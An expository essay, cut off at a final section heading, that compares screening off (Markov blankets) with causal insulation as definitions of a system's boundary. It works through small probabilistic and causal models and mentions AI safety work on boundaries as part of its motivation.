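# Conditional Independence and Causal Insulation as Definitions of a Boundary

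## Two definitions of a boundary

A boundary separates a system from its surroundings. A cell has a membrane, an animal has a skin, and a house has walls. Researchers in statistics, theoretical biology and AI safety have looked for a definition that fits all of these cases, whatever the boundary is made of, and they have built on two different ideas. The first is conditional independence, which philosophers call screening off. It means that once an observer knows the state of the boundary, she learns nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. The second is causal insulation, which means that if someone holds the boundary fixed, changing one side has no effect on the other.

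A locked house has a dog inside, a bell at the door and a street in front. An observer who can hear the bell might ask whether looking at the front step would help her guess if the dog is barking. An experimenter who controls the bell might ask whether sending a visitor to the step would change what the dog does. These are different questions, since the observer only watches and the experimenter acts. They are easy to confuse because the answer to both is no in an ordinary house, but in some systems the answers differ.

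People who work on AI safety want a definition of a boundary because a rule that AI systems must not intrude on people's bodies, homes or institutions can't be applied without a test for intrusion. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* explains in plain language a proposal by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch also expects that people with quite different values could agree on whether something crossed a boundary, because the test would depend only on information and causation.

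In what follows V stands for the inside (Critch's "viscera"), B for the boundary and E for the outside, or environment.

### Screening off

Suppose that somebody checks on the house at many random moments. A visitor is on the step at 20% of them. The bell rings 90% of the time when a visitor is there and, because the wiring is poor, 5% of the time when nobody is. The dog barks 80% of the time when the bell is ringing and 10% of the time when it is silent. Multiplying these figures gives a probability for each of the eight possible combinations:

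| | Dog barks | Dog is quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor, bell rings | 0.144 | 0.036 |
| Visitor, bell silent | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| No visitor, bell rings | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| No visitor, bell silent | 0.076 | 0.684 |

Statisticians call such a list a joint distribution and write it P(v,b,e), where v, b and e are particular values of the variables V, B and E. It contains everything an observer could learn by watching the three variables, however long she watched.

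The dog barks 73% of the time when there is a visitor and 13.5% of the time when there is none, so a glance at the step helps to predict the dog. For someone who can hear the bell, the glance is useless. When the bell rings the dog barks 80% of the time with a visitor (0.144 out of 0.180) and 80% of the time without one (0.032 out of 0.040), and when the bell is silent the figure is 10% in both cases. The bell screens the dog off from the street. In general, B screens off V from E when

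P(v,e | b) = P(v | b) P(e | b)

for all values v and e and every b that has a positive probability. The upright bar means "given". An equivalent condition is P(v | e,b) = P(v | b): adding e to what the observer already knows leaves her estimate of v where it was.

Real data seldom meet such an equation exactly, so researchers also need a measure of how far a system departs from it. Mutual information, I(V;E), is the average number of bits that one variable gives about another, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. In the house, knowing about the visitor gives about 0.19 bits about the dog, out of the 0.82 bits of uncertainty that there are to remove. Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for an observer who already knows B:

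I(V;E | B) = Σ P(v,b,e) log₂ [ P(v,e | b) / (P(v | b) P(e | b)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. If screening off holds, every fraction in the brackets equals 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the sum. The converse is also true, because the sum is never negative and reaches zero only when all the fractions equal 1. So I(V;E | B) = 0 is another way to write the definition, and a small positive value means that the boundary screens off the inside almost completely.

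Both formulas stay the same if V and E are swapped. The number of bits is the same whether the boundary screens the dog off from the street or the street off from the dog, so the definition does not distinguish incoming influence from outgoing influence.

The term "screening off" comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose unfinished book *The Direction of Time* appeared in 1956, three years after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights. They eat together, and on one night in ten the food is bad. Each of them then falls ill with probability 0.8, against 0.1 on other nights. Overall, each is ill on 17% of nights, so if the illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but the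 actual figure is 7.3%. Among the nights with bad food, the correlation disappears, because both fall ill with probability 0.64, which is 0.8 times 0.8. Reichenbach's principle was that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that screens them off from each other. He wanted to infer causal relations, and even the direction of causation, from probabilities. Screening off therefore entered philosophy as a clue to causes, which helps explain why people still read causal meaning into it.

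Most people now meet the idea in the form the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it in 1988, the Markov blanket. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) restates his definition. A Markov blanket of a variable is any set of variables that makes it independent of all the remaining ones. Such a set may contain more variables than it needs, and Pearl called a minimal one a Markov boundary. Later writers often blur the two terms. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026), for instance, reserves "Markov blanket" for the minimal set. The original use was practical. Someone who wants to predict one variable out of thousands can keep its blanket and ignore the rest. The blanket contains the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and, less obviously, the other direct causes of those effects. If V,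 B and E together cover all the variables, then B screens off V from E exactly when B is a Markov blanket of V in Pearl's looser sense.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues treated the Markov blanket as the actual border between an organism and its environment. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be features of the world, and object that writers conflate the two. They argue that the mathematics alone cannot settle where a mind or an organism ends, and that any argument that seems to do so relies on further assumptions. Physical boundaries may still screen off their insides, but anyone who claims that they do needs evidence about the physical system as well as a theorem about graphs.

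### Causal insulation

The table of eight probabilities does not show what would happen if somebody interfered with the house. The same probabilities would fit a house in which the dog's barking sets off a sound-sensitive bell and the bell draws visitors from the street. Pearl (2009) notes in *Causal inference in statistics* that the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases likewise does not determine whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease.

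To describe the missing part, Pearl uses a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects, together with one equation per variable for the mechanism that produces it. For the ordinary house the graph is E → B → V, and the equations are

e = f_E(u_E)
b = f_B(e, u_B)
v = f_V(b, u_V).

The u terms cover everything else that matters, such as bad wiring or the dog's mood, and here they are independent of one another. The strong claims in such a model are its omissions. Leaving e out of the last equation means assuming that the dog can notice a visitor only by the bell.

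An intervention, written do(b), replaces the equation for B with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the house, this means disconnecting the button and working the bell by hand. An observer who hears a ring should raise her estimate that someone is on the step from 20% to 82% (0.180 out of 0.220), but an experimenter who causes the ring should leave hers at 20%, because ringing a bell does not bring anybody to the door. The joint distribution is a product with one factor for each mechanism, P(e) P(b | e) P(v | b). The intervention removes the factor for the variable that the experimenter controls, which leaves P(e) P(v | b).

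With this notation, a boundary insulates the inside from the outside if

P(v | do(b), do(e)) = P(v | do(b)),

and it insulates the outside from the inside if

P(e | do(b), do(v)) = P(e | do(b)),

in each case for all values of the three variables. In words: with the boundary fixed by intervention, also setting the state of one side leaves the probabilities on the other side as they were. The ordinary house passes in both directions. With the bell forced to ring, the dog barks 80% of the time whether the experimenter sends a visitor, keeps visitors away or leaves the street alone.

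The last comparison, with the street left alone, can reveal effects that a comparison of only the forced settings would miss. Niemiro (2024), in *Probabilistic and Graphical Models of Causality*, imagines two towns connected by two railway tracks. A train from one town picks a track at random, and the oncoming train always takes the other, so the trains never crash. If the oncoming train is instead forced onto a particular track, the trains crash half the time, whichever track it is. Comparing only the two forced settings would therefore show no difference, wrongly implying that the oncoming train's choice of track has no effect on crashes. Niemiro uses this example to criticize an earlier definition by Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani, and requires instead that the forced cases match the unforced one, as the equations above do.

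*Agent Incentives* (2021), a paper on what AI systems have reason to control, uses a stricter definition from David Galles and Pearl, under which one variable is irrelevant to another only if changing it makes no difference in any individual case when all background factors stay the same. A change that made half of all dogs bark and silenced the other half could leave the percentage of barking dogs the same, but it would not count as irrelevant under this definition. Nobody can run the same moment twice, so experiments generally have to use the weaker version, which is about probabilities.

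An insulated house can still respond to the street. Visitors can make the dog bark by ringing the bell without the house losing its boundary. Holding B fixed blocks that route, so the test detects only bypass influence, an effect of one side on the other that does not pass through the boundary. Whether the house counts as insulated therefore depends on what B includes. If the dog can hear footsteps through a gap under the door, and the sound in the gap is not part of B, then e belongs in the equation for v and inward insulation fails. Counting that sound as part of B restores insulation without any change to the house.

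Statisticians have a related notion, the direct effect, which is the influence a cause still has when the variables between it and its effect are held constant. Pearl (2001) extended it to a version that does not require fixing those variables, to describe how causes act under natural conditions. Insulation is closer to the older, experimental version. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* applies much the same idea to whole graphs. If a variable's direct causes are held constant, interventions on variables that are not its neighbours should not affect it.

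Unlike screening off, insulation has a direction. Suppose an alarm in the hall can summon a patrol car by radio, and B includes the walls, the door and the bell but not the radio. Events inside the house can then affect the outside without going through B, so outward insulation fails. Inward insulation still holds, because outside events can affect the inside only through B.

The idea that a cause is something one could use to change its effect is older than this notation. Pearl traces the modelling of interventions to economists of the 1940s and after, and then to the 1993 book by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, which calls the rule for striking out factors the "manipulation theorem". His own contribution includes the do-operator and a sharp distinction between associational concepts, which can be defined from a joint distribution, and causal concepts, which cannot. He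 lists conditional independence as associational and "holding constant" as causal, so screening off is an associational concept and insulation is a causal one. To draw conclusions about insulation from facts about screening off, a researcher has to add an experiment or a causal assumption that observation cannot test. According to *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, observational data almost always leave questions about interventions open.

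### Inside and outside over time

So far, influence has run only from the street to the dog, but in a real house the visitor hears the barking and leaves. To include this, we can split B into P, the part through which the outside influences the inside (the bell), and A, the part through which the inside influences the outside (the sound of barking at the door). The arrows now form a cycle, E → P → V → A → E. The recipe from the last section is therefore no longer reliable, because multiplying one factor per variable is guaranteed to give a proper joint distribution only when there are no cycles.

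Giving every variable a time index solves this problem. The visitor at one moment affects the bell at the next, the bell affects the dog a moment later, and the barking affects where the visitor is after that. Every arrow points forward in time, so no circle can form. Niemiro remarks that we then no longer have to choose which variable is the cause and which the effect, since each can influence the later states of the other. Bruineberg and colleagues mention the same method for the networks in which Pearl defined his blankets.

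When the variables are indexed by time, "B screens off V from E" is incomplete until we specify the times. One version takes all three variables at the same time t. This version can fail even in a house with no bypass. Half a minute after the bell stops, the dog is still excited and the visitor is still on the garden path, and the bell's silence at that moment does not explain the link between them. Another version requires that the outside at time t not help predict the inside at t + 1 once the inside and the boundary at t are known. The definition of insulation must also specify times, because fixing the bell for one second does not close the route through it for the rest of the evening. An experimenter has to set B throughout the period she is studying.

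The one-step-ahead version also has a direction, which screening off at a single moment lacks. The amount that the street's current state adds to a forecast of the dog differs from the amount that the dog's current state adds to a forecast of the street. Critch's two measures of leakage through a boundary, infiltration (inward) and exfiltration (outward), are conditional mutual informations of this kind. A researcher still computes both from a joint distribution, without intervening on anything.

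## What can be proved about the two definitions

Any proof that connects screening off with insulation needs an assumption about how causes produce the joint distribution. Under one such assumption, faithfulness, a boundary that screens off the inside also insulates it, but a boundary can insulate the inside without screening it off. Without faithfulness, the same observations can come from a house with an intact boundary or from one with a broken boundary.

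### From causes to independence

The causal Markov condition holds in any causal graph that has no cycles and no hidden factor influencing more than one variable. Under this condition, an observer who knows a variable's direct causes learns nothing more about it from any other variable that it does not affect. This follows from the model's equations, because once the direct causes are fixed, only the variable's own u term can still change it, and that term is independent of everything except the variable and its effects.

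For the ordinary house, E → B → V, the condition implies that B screens off V from E. The joint distribution is P(e) P(b | e) P(v | b), and the product of the first two factors equals P(b) P(e | b), so dividing by P(b) gives P(v,e | b) = P(v | b) P(e | b). In real systems, the doubtful assumption is usually that there are no hidden common causes. *Finding Latent Causes in Causal Networks* describes this assumption as untestable in practice and often violated.

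Larger graphs contain many trails, which are sequences of variables joined by arrows pointing either way. Three patterns can occur in the middle of a trail, and Niemiro gives an everyday example of each. In a chain, a person who has no Christmas gifts goes to a busy shopping mall and catches COVID-19. Having no gifts predicts the illness, but not for someone who already knows whether the person went to the mall. In a fork, an evening in the pub causes both a headache and waking up in galoshes, so the galoshes predict the headache only for someone who doesn't know about the pub. In a collider, burglaries and earthquakes are independent, but both set off an alarm. For someone who knows the alarm is ringing, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

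A set B blocks a trail if the trail contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in B. B also blocks it if the trail contains a collider and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in B. If B blocks every trail between V and E, it d-separates them. Pearl proved in the 1980s that V and E are then independent given B.

Niemiro proves this by simplifying the graph. He keeps only the variables in V, B and E and their direct and indirect causes, draws a line between any two of these that share an effect within the set, and erases the arrowheads. B d-separates V from E exactly when every path between them in the new graph passes through B. The joint distribution is a product of factors, each involving one variable and its direct causes, and the new graph links all the variables within a factor. So if B cuts the graph in two, no factor contains variables from both sides, and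 the product splits into a function of v and b times a function of e and b. This is equivalent to B screening off V from E.

### From independence back to causes

If B d-separates V from E in the graph, then V and E are conditionally independent given B in the distribution. The converse is not guaranteed, and the assumption that it holds is called faithfulness.

A variable can satisfy conditional independence without providing causal insulation, even in a simple system. Let e be the temperature outdoors, measured from its average, and let the temperature indoors be v = e + u, because the wall leaks heat. A meter in the wall shows b = e + v + w. Suppose that e, u and w are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Then the covariance of e and v is 1, that of e and b is 2, that of v and b is 3, and the variance of b is 6. Given the meter reading, the covariance of e and v is 1 −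 (2 × 3)/6 = 0. Because the variables are normal, the two temperatures are therefore independent given the reading. Yet if somebody warms the outside by one degree, the inside also warms by one degree, even if she forces the meter to show a fixed value. The conditional covariance is zero because these particular numbers make two effects cancel. Warmth outdoors raises the temperature indoors, but once the noisy sum of the two temperatures is known, a high value of one suggests a low value of the other.

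A slight change in any of the coefficients would bring the dependence back. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites a general result that, for any fixed graph, the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so a random draw from a smooth distribution would almost never hit them. This is less reassuring for boundaries because engineers design thermostats to cancel disturbances, and evolution has done something similar with body temperature, so the parameters of such systems are not random draws. A near-cancellation would also leave a dependence too weak to detect in limited data.

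When faithfulness holds, screening off implies insulation. Suppose B screens off V from E. By faithfulness, B blocks every trail between them, including every directed path (a trail whose arrows all point the same way). A directed path has no colliders, so B can block it only by containing one of its variables. Niemiro proves that B insulates V from E whenever every directed path from E to V passes through B, a condition he calls u-separation, for "unidirectional". The same argument applies to paths from V to E, and it holds with hidden common causes as long as the graph includes them.

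The reverse argument fails because u-separation does not restrict trails with forks or colliders. If a hidden factor influences both V and E, or if B contains a common effect of the two, V and E can be perfectly insulated and still be dependent given B.

### Parents, children and co-parents

D-separation also explains why a variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, or in the usual terms its parents, children and co-parents. Cohen and Parmentier (2019), in *Two generalizations of Markov blankets*, trace this rule to Pearl and to Spirtes and his colleagues. It holds in graphs without cycles or hidden common causes, and it follows from the product formula. Considered as a function of v alone, the joint distribution is proportional to

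P(v | parents of V) × ∏ P(c | parents of C),

where the product runs over the children C of V. The other factors do not contain v, so they cancel when we compute the probability of v given everything else. The variables that remain are the parents, the children and the co-parents.

The set cannot be smaller. A single arrow joins V to each parent and each child, with no variable in between that could block it, so the blanket must contain them all. A co-parent has no such arrow and belongs in the blanket only because the child it shares with V is already there. Suppose that a dog's barking and ambulance sirens both wake a baby next door. The sirens alone give no information about whether the dog barked. But an observer who knows that the baby is awake has conditioned on a collider, so hearing no siren makes her more confident that the dog barked.

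The siren is irrelevant to insulation. Intervening to hold the dog's parents and children fixed cuts every directed path between the dog and the remaining variables, so neither can affect the other. A variable's parents and children therefore insulate it, but they fail to screen it off whenever it has a co-parent outside that set. The two definitions can thus differ even in ordinary graphs with no cycles, hidden causes or coincidental cancellations. Co-parents still provide evidence about causes. Pellet and Elisseeff (2008), in *Using Markov Blankets for Causal Structure Learning*, use them to detect colliders, which reveal the directions of some of the arrows.

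Interventions can also change what a blanket indicates about the inside. If the neighbours give the baby a sedative, its silence stops being evidence that the dog is quiet, but the bell still predicts barking as well as before. Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, studies the "stable blanket", the smallest set of variables that keeps as much predictive information as possible while its relation to the target stays the same under interventions elsewhere. In a graph without hidden variables, the stable blanket leaves out any child that somebody intervenes on and everything downstream of that child. In one of Xiang's examples, the Markov blanket has six variables and the stable blanket has four.

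### One distribution, several sets of causes

Even when a boundary both screens off and insulates, the distribution may not reveal who can influence whom. The eight probabilities for the house fit E → B → V, but they fit two other graphs equally well. One is V → B → E, the house with the sound-sensitive bell. In the other, V ← B → E, the bell rings by itself, excites the dog and brings somebody to the door. Bayes' rule turns any one of the three factorizations into the others:

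P(e) P(b | e) P(v | b) = P(v) P(b | v) P(e | b) = P(b) P(v | b) P(e | b).

Each graph has B in the middle of a chain or a fork, so B screens off V from E in all of them. Interventions give different results:

| | E → B → V | V → B → E | V ← B → E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog barks when someone sends a visitor | 73% | 25% | 25% |
| Dog barks when someone forces the bell to ring | 80% | 25% | 80% |
| Visitor is there when someone forces the bell to ring | 20% | 82% | 82% |
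| Visitor is there when someone makes the dog bark | 20% | 57% | 20% |

B insulates the two sides in all three houses because no influence bypasses it. The houses differ in the influence that passes through B. The house on the left is the only one where someone can disturb the dog by way of the street.

An observer can rule out some alternatives. *A Recursive Markov Boundary-Based Approach to Causal Structure Learning* (2020) restates a theorem by Thomas Verma and Pearl: two acyclic graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders between unlinked variables. The collider E → B ← V therefore implies different independences from the three graphs in the table, because V and E are independent until the observer learns B. Given faithfulness and no hidden common causes, perfect observational data would distinguish the collider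 from those three graphs, but not the three from one another.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this is normal. They sort questions into three layers: what an observer would see, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every causal model, the answers on one layer do not determine the answers on the layer above. As with faithfulness, "almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions, because for any model they can build another with the same observational distribution and different responses to intervention.

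One of their constructions makes every variable depend only on a single hidden factor. In the house example, this factor would be like a script that lists, for every moment, whether there is a visitor, whether the bell rings and whether the dog barks, with the same frequencies as the original table. The visitor, the bell and the dog follow the script and do not affect one another. Insulation is then perfect for any table of frequencies, including one in which the bell does not screen off anything.

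Suppose that the dog also barks whenever events on the step depart from the script. Events never depart from it unless somebody interferes, so the observed frequencies do not change. But an experimenter who holds the bell fixed and keeps a visitor on the step all day will find the dog barking 94.6% of the time, compared with 25.4% when the street is left alone. The eight probabilities that satisfied the definition of screening off are therefore compatible with both perfect insulation and a large bypass. Bareinboim and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which treatment and recovery are independent in the data even though treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

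Faithfulness excludes both scripted houses. The script is a common cause that the bell does not block, so it should leave some dependence between the dog and the street. Inferring insulation from screening off therefore requires assuming faithfulness, and more data of the same kind cannot replace that assumption. Ibeling and Icard proved a topological version of the hierarchy theorem and conclude that assumptions strong enough to justify causal inference cannot be verified statistically, even in principle. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) finds that, even with unlimited observational data, the additional information needed to answer questions about interventions grows in proportion to n² in one family of models with n variables.

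Causal inference is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly. If a researcher knows the graph and there are no hidden common causes, she can compute the effect of any intervention from observational data by removing the factors of the variables she sets. If there are hidden common causes, she can compute the effects of only some interventions. She has to learn the graph from another source, such as earlier experiments or an understanding of how the parts work.

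### Hidden common causes and larger blankets

Hidden common causes also change which variables belong to a blanket. In mixed graphs, a two-headed arrow between two observed variables represents a hidden cause of both. Suppose that V ↔ C ↔ D. C shares a hidden cause with V, so it belongs to V's blanket. But C is a collider on the trail from V to D, and conditioning on it opens that trail, so D must also be in the blanket. The argument repeats for any variable that shares a hidden cause with D, and the parents of all these variables belong to the blanket for the same reason that co-parents do.

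Variables connected through a series of hidden common causes form a district. The blanket of V contains the rest of V's district, the children of V with their districts, and the parents of everything in these districts. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* traces the result to work by Thomas Richardson in 2003 and later by Pellet and Elisseeff. Xiang gives a full proof that the set is sufficient and that no variable can be left out. If the series of hidden common causes is long enough, the blanket can include variables far from V in the graph.

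An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the two kinds of boundary can differ. In part of one graph, A affects C, C affects D, and D is the only parent of a target variable T. A hidden factor influences both C and T. Knowing D is not enough to screen off T, since C still carries information about the hidden factor. Once C is known too, A becomes informative, because it helps to explain C's value. The blanket of T is therefore D, C and A. But to insulate T, an experimenter need only hold D fixed, since every directed path to T passes through D. If she instead sets C by intervention, she cuts it off from the hidden factor, and D alone is then enough to screen off T.

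There are even systems with insulation and no screening off whatsoever. Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*, examine four observed variables, where X₁ affects X₂ and X₃, X₂ affects X₃, X₃ affects X₄, and a hidden factor influences X₂ and X₄. This graph implies no conditional independence among the observed variables. If we treat X₃ as the boundary of X₄, it does not screen off X₄ from X₁, because X₃ is downstream of the collider X₂. But when an experimenter fixes X₃, X₄ no longer depends on X₁. The observational data reflect this fact in a less obvious way. The sum

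Σ P(x₄ | x₁,x₂,x₃) P(x₂ | x₁),

taken over all values of x₂, comes out the same for every x₁, and in this graph the sum equals the probability of x₄ when somebody sets X₃. A researcher who tests only for conditional independence would miss it.

### Markov boundaries for predicting treatment

Doctors face a version of this problem when they use measurements made before a treatment to predict how a patient will respond to it. *Causal Markov Boundaries* (Triantafillou, Jabbari and Cooper, 2021) distinguishes three sets of variables for a treatment X and an outcome Y. The observational Markov boundary is the smallest set that gives the best prediction of Y in ordinary records, where no experiment sets X. The interventional Markov boundary is the smallest set that does so in data from an experiment that sets X. A causal Markov boundary is used to predict the result of setting X from the ordinary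 records alone. Its variables must make that prediction computable from the records, none of them may be superfluous, and adding any others must either fail to improve the prediction or make it impossible to compute.

The main example has two earlier measurements, M and N. The reported properties match those of a system in which X affects Y and three hidden factors link X with M, M with N, and N with Y. If an experimenter sets X, both measurements help predict Y, because N shares a cause with Y and M helps show whether N's value is due to that cause or to another. The interventional Markov boundary is therefore X, M and N.

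A researcher who has only the ordinary records cannot use both measurements. M and N are both colliders on the trail of hidden factors between X and Y, and conditioning on both opens the trail. The data then mix the effect of the treatment with the influence of the hidden factors, so she cannot compute P(y | do(x), m, n) from them. If she leaves M out, the trail stays blocked and P(y | do(x), n) equals P(y | x, n). She could also use M without N, but M alone does not improve the prediction. X and N therefore form the causal Markov boundary.

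Unlike an ordinary Markov boundary, this set does not make the remaining variables redundant. M still contains information about the outcome of the treatment, but using it requires an experiment. Assuming faithfulness in the experimental data, Triantafillou and colleagues prove that every causal Markov boundary is a subset of the observational one. There may be several causal Markov boundaries, or none, for example when a hidden factor directly influences both the treatment and the outcome.

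### Separate conditions for separate times

For variables that change over time, Niemiro gives a different graphical condition for each kind of independence. Each node in his graphs represents the whole history of one variable, and the graphs may contain cycles. The table applies his conditions to the one-way house, E → B → V.

| What should be independent | Name of the condition | E → B → V |
|---|---|---|
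| V from settings of E, with the history of B fixed by intervention | u-separation | satisfied |
| The whole histories of V and E, given the whole history of B | d-separation | satisfied |
| The next state of V and the past of E, given the past of V and B | δ-separation | satisfied |
| The entire future of V and the past of E, given the past of V and B | ε-separation | not satisfied |
| V and E at one moment in the steady state, given B at that moment | c-separation | not satisfied |

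The fourth condition fails because a visitor on the path now may ring the bell in a minute and make the dog bark. So his presence helps predict the dog's later behaviour, even for someone who knows everything the bell and the dog have done so far.

The last row concerns the steady-state distribution, the probabilities of the system's states at a single moment once these probabilities have stopped changing. The condition for independence here is c-separation, which requires every trail between V and E to contain a collider such that neither it nor anything downstream of it is in B. Chains and forks through B no longer count as blocked, because whether the bell rang half a minute ago cannot be inferred from its present state. C-separation therefore fails whenever the outside influences the inside, even if only through the boundary. Niemiro proved that c-separation guarantees independence in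 the steady state and conjectures that no weaker condition does. A system without c-separation can still satisfy steady-state screening off, but this depends on its particular transition probabilities and cannot be established from the arrows of the graph alone.

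## Small models in which the definitions disagree

Screening off can fail when neither side affects the other and hold when one side completely controls the other. Five small models show how. V, B and E take only the values 0 and 1 in each model, so a reader can work out by hand what an observer and an experimenter would find. The observer computes I(V;E | B), while the experimenter holds B fixed, sets E to 0 and then to 1, and compares how often V equals 1. Each model describes a single moment, and separate moments are independent.

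### A hidden common cause

A house has a lamp in the hall, and the street outside has another. Each lamp is controlled by its own daylight sensor, which is right 90% of the time, and it is dark half of the time. Let V be the hall lamp, E the street lamp and B the front door, which is open or shut at random, independently of the lamps. Darkness is a hidden variable that affects both lamps.

The lamps agree if both sensors are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which makes 82% of the time. Someone who sees the street lamp burning should therefore raise her estimate that the hall lamp is on from 50% to 82%. To turn this into bits, let

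h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

be the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The lamps share 1 − h(0.18), or about 0.32 bits. The state of the door makes no difference to this, so I(V;E | B) is also 0.32 bits and screening off fails.

If an experimenter switches either lamp on or off by hand, the other is still on 50% of the time. Neither lamp affects the other, so the door insulates the two sides in both directions.

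Adding the darkness to B would restore screening off, but darkness is not part of a door. A boundary that registers the darkness imperfectly restores screening off only in part. If the door has its own daylight sensor, also right 90% of the time, I(V;E | B) falls from 0.32 bits only to 0.09 bits. Real insides and outsides share many such causes, including the seasons, the time of day and the power supply, and few boundaries register them all exactly.

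### A common effect in the boundary

Now suppose an alarm in the outer wall goes off if there is smoke in the kitchen, the street, or both. To keep the arithmetic simple, let there be smoke in each place half of the time, independently. V is smoke in the kitchen, E is smoke in the street, and B is the alarm, so B = V OR E.

When the alarm is silent, which is a quarter of the time, there is no smoke in either place, so the street adds no information about the kitchen. When it rings, three combinations remain, each with probability 1/3: smoke in both places, only in the kitchen, or only in the street. An observer who hears the alarm and sees a clear street knows that the kitchen is smoky. If she sees smoke in the street, the probability of smoke in the kitchen is only 1/2. When the alarm rings, the street therefore gives about 0.25 bits of information about the kitchen, and the average over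 ringing and silence is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19 bits. If the observer doesn't know whether the alarm is ringing, the street gives no information about the kitchen.

Whether the experimenter forces the alarm to ring or to stay silent, lighting a fire in the street leaves the probability of smoke in the kitchen at 1/2. Causal insulation therefore holds, and the dependence comes entirely from observing the state of the boundary.

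Epidemiologists know this effect well, because a patient's presence in a hospital or a study is often a common effect of two conditions. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* gives an example with the same structure as the alarm. Ear infections and throat infections may be independent in the population, but among visitors to an ear, nose and throat clinic, those without an ear infection are more likely to have a throat infection. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls this collider bias and contrasts it with confounding, the bias from a common cause, which conditioning on that cause removes. The definition of screening off always conditions on the whole boundary, so it removes confounding by any common cause inside B but introduces collider bias from any common effect there.

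Adjusting the probabilities does not help. When V and E are independent, Bayes' rule gives

P(v,e | B = 1) ∝ P(v) P(e) P(B = 1 | v,e).

The two sides stay independent while the alarm rings only if P(B = 1 | v,e) splits into a function of v times a function of e, and they stay independent during silence only if P(B = 0 | v,e) splits in the same way. The alarm meets the second condition, so silence creates no dependence. But the two probabilities add up to 1, so both can split only if one side has no effect on the alarm. A boundary with two states therefore cannot screen off the inside from the outside if they are independent and both affect it. A boundary with more states can, for example if the alarm has one light for the kitchen and another for the street, and each light responds only to its own side. Every factor then splits, and I(V;E | B) is zero even if the lights are unreliable.

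Replacing OR with XOR makes the effect as large as possible. The XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. In a model cell, the salt concentration is high or low with equal probability, and so is that of the surrounding water. The membrane bursts whenever the two differ, so whether it has burst is V XOR E. Among intact cells, the salt in the water predicts the salt in the cell perfectly, so the two share 1 bit of information, although no salt has crossed the membrane.

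Collecting only living cells conditions on the boundary, even if the biologist doesn't intend it. Recording security footage only while the alarm is ringing does the same. In the OR model, that footage would show a correlation of −0.5 between smoke in the kitchen and smoke in the street. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) describes the same mechanism in large health studies, where people differ in their willingness to join and in how long they stay. The paper observes that researchers often accept that selection distorts estimates of how common a disease is, but assume that it does little harm to estimates of associations. That assumption is unsafe because selection can amount to conditioning on a collider.

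Treating an imperfect copy of the alarm signal as the boundary has a similar but weaker effect. If the copy is right 90% of the time, 0.12 of the 0.19 bits remain. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* mentions the "obesity paradox", the finding that obesity often appears to go with lower mortality among old or chronically ill people, although it goes with higher mortality in the whole population. Collider bias is one suggested explanation.

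*Collider stratification bias II* reports a result by Sander Greenland that collider bias can be about as large as confounding when both variables act directly on the collider, and describes smaller biases when the links are less direct. Boundaries tend to fall into the direct case, because a membrane or a wall is by definition the part that both sides touch.

### The doctor's hammer

Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk test to show how this affects the idea that a Markov blanket marks the edge of an organism. A doctor taps a patient below the kneecap with a hammer, and the leg kicks. In their graph, the doctor's intention leads to the hammer blow, and the patient's own intention leads to a motor command in the brain. The blow and the command both act on spinal neurons, which move the leg.

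If the inside is the motor command in the patient's brain, its Markov blanket contains the intention that causes it and the spinal neurons it affects. By the co-parent rule, the blanket also contains the hammer in the doctor's hand, because the hammer acts on the same neurons. In his 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup", which Bruineberg and colleagues examine, Friston counted co-parents among the "active states", the part of the boundary through which a system acts on the world. Under that rule, the hammer would be one of the patient's means of acting.

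If either the blow or the command is enough to make the neurons fire, this case has the same structure as the smoke alarm. An observer who knows that the neurons fired and that there was no blow can infer a command. An experimenter would have no reason to include the hammer in the boundary, because tapping does not affect the command once she holds the patient's intention and the spinal neurons fixed.

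Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the same problem arises if the spinal neurons are taken as the inside and the movement of the leg as the boundary. Someone else could kick the patient's leg, and the kick would be another cause of the movement and so a co-parent of the neurons. A better objection to the example is that the graph is too coarse. The hammer stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the neurons, and in a finer graph this signal would replace the hammer in the blanket. The signal, unlike the hammer, belongs to the patient's body. But then the contents of the blanket depend on how finely the modeller has divided the causal chain, and Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that there is a last link to stop at. Insulation also depends on the choice of variables, but it does not require the hammer to be part of the patient's boundary at any level of detail.

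### A channel that nobody has used

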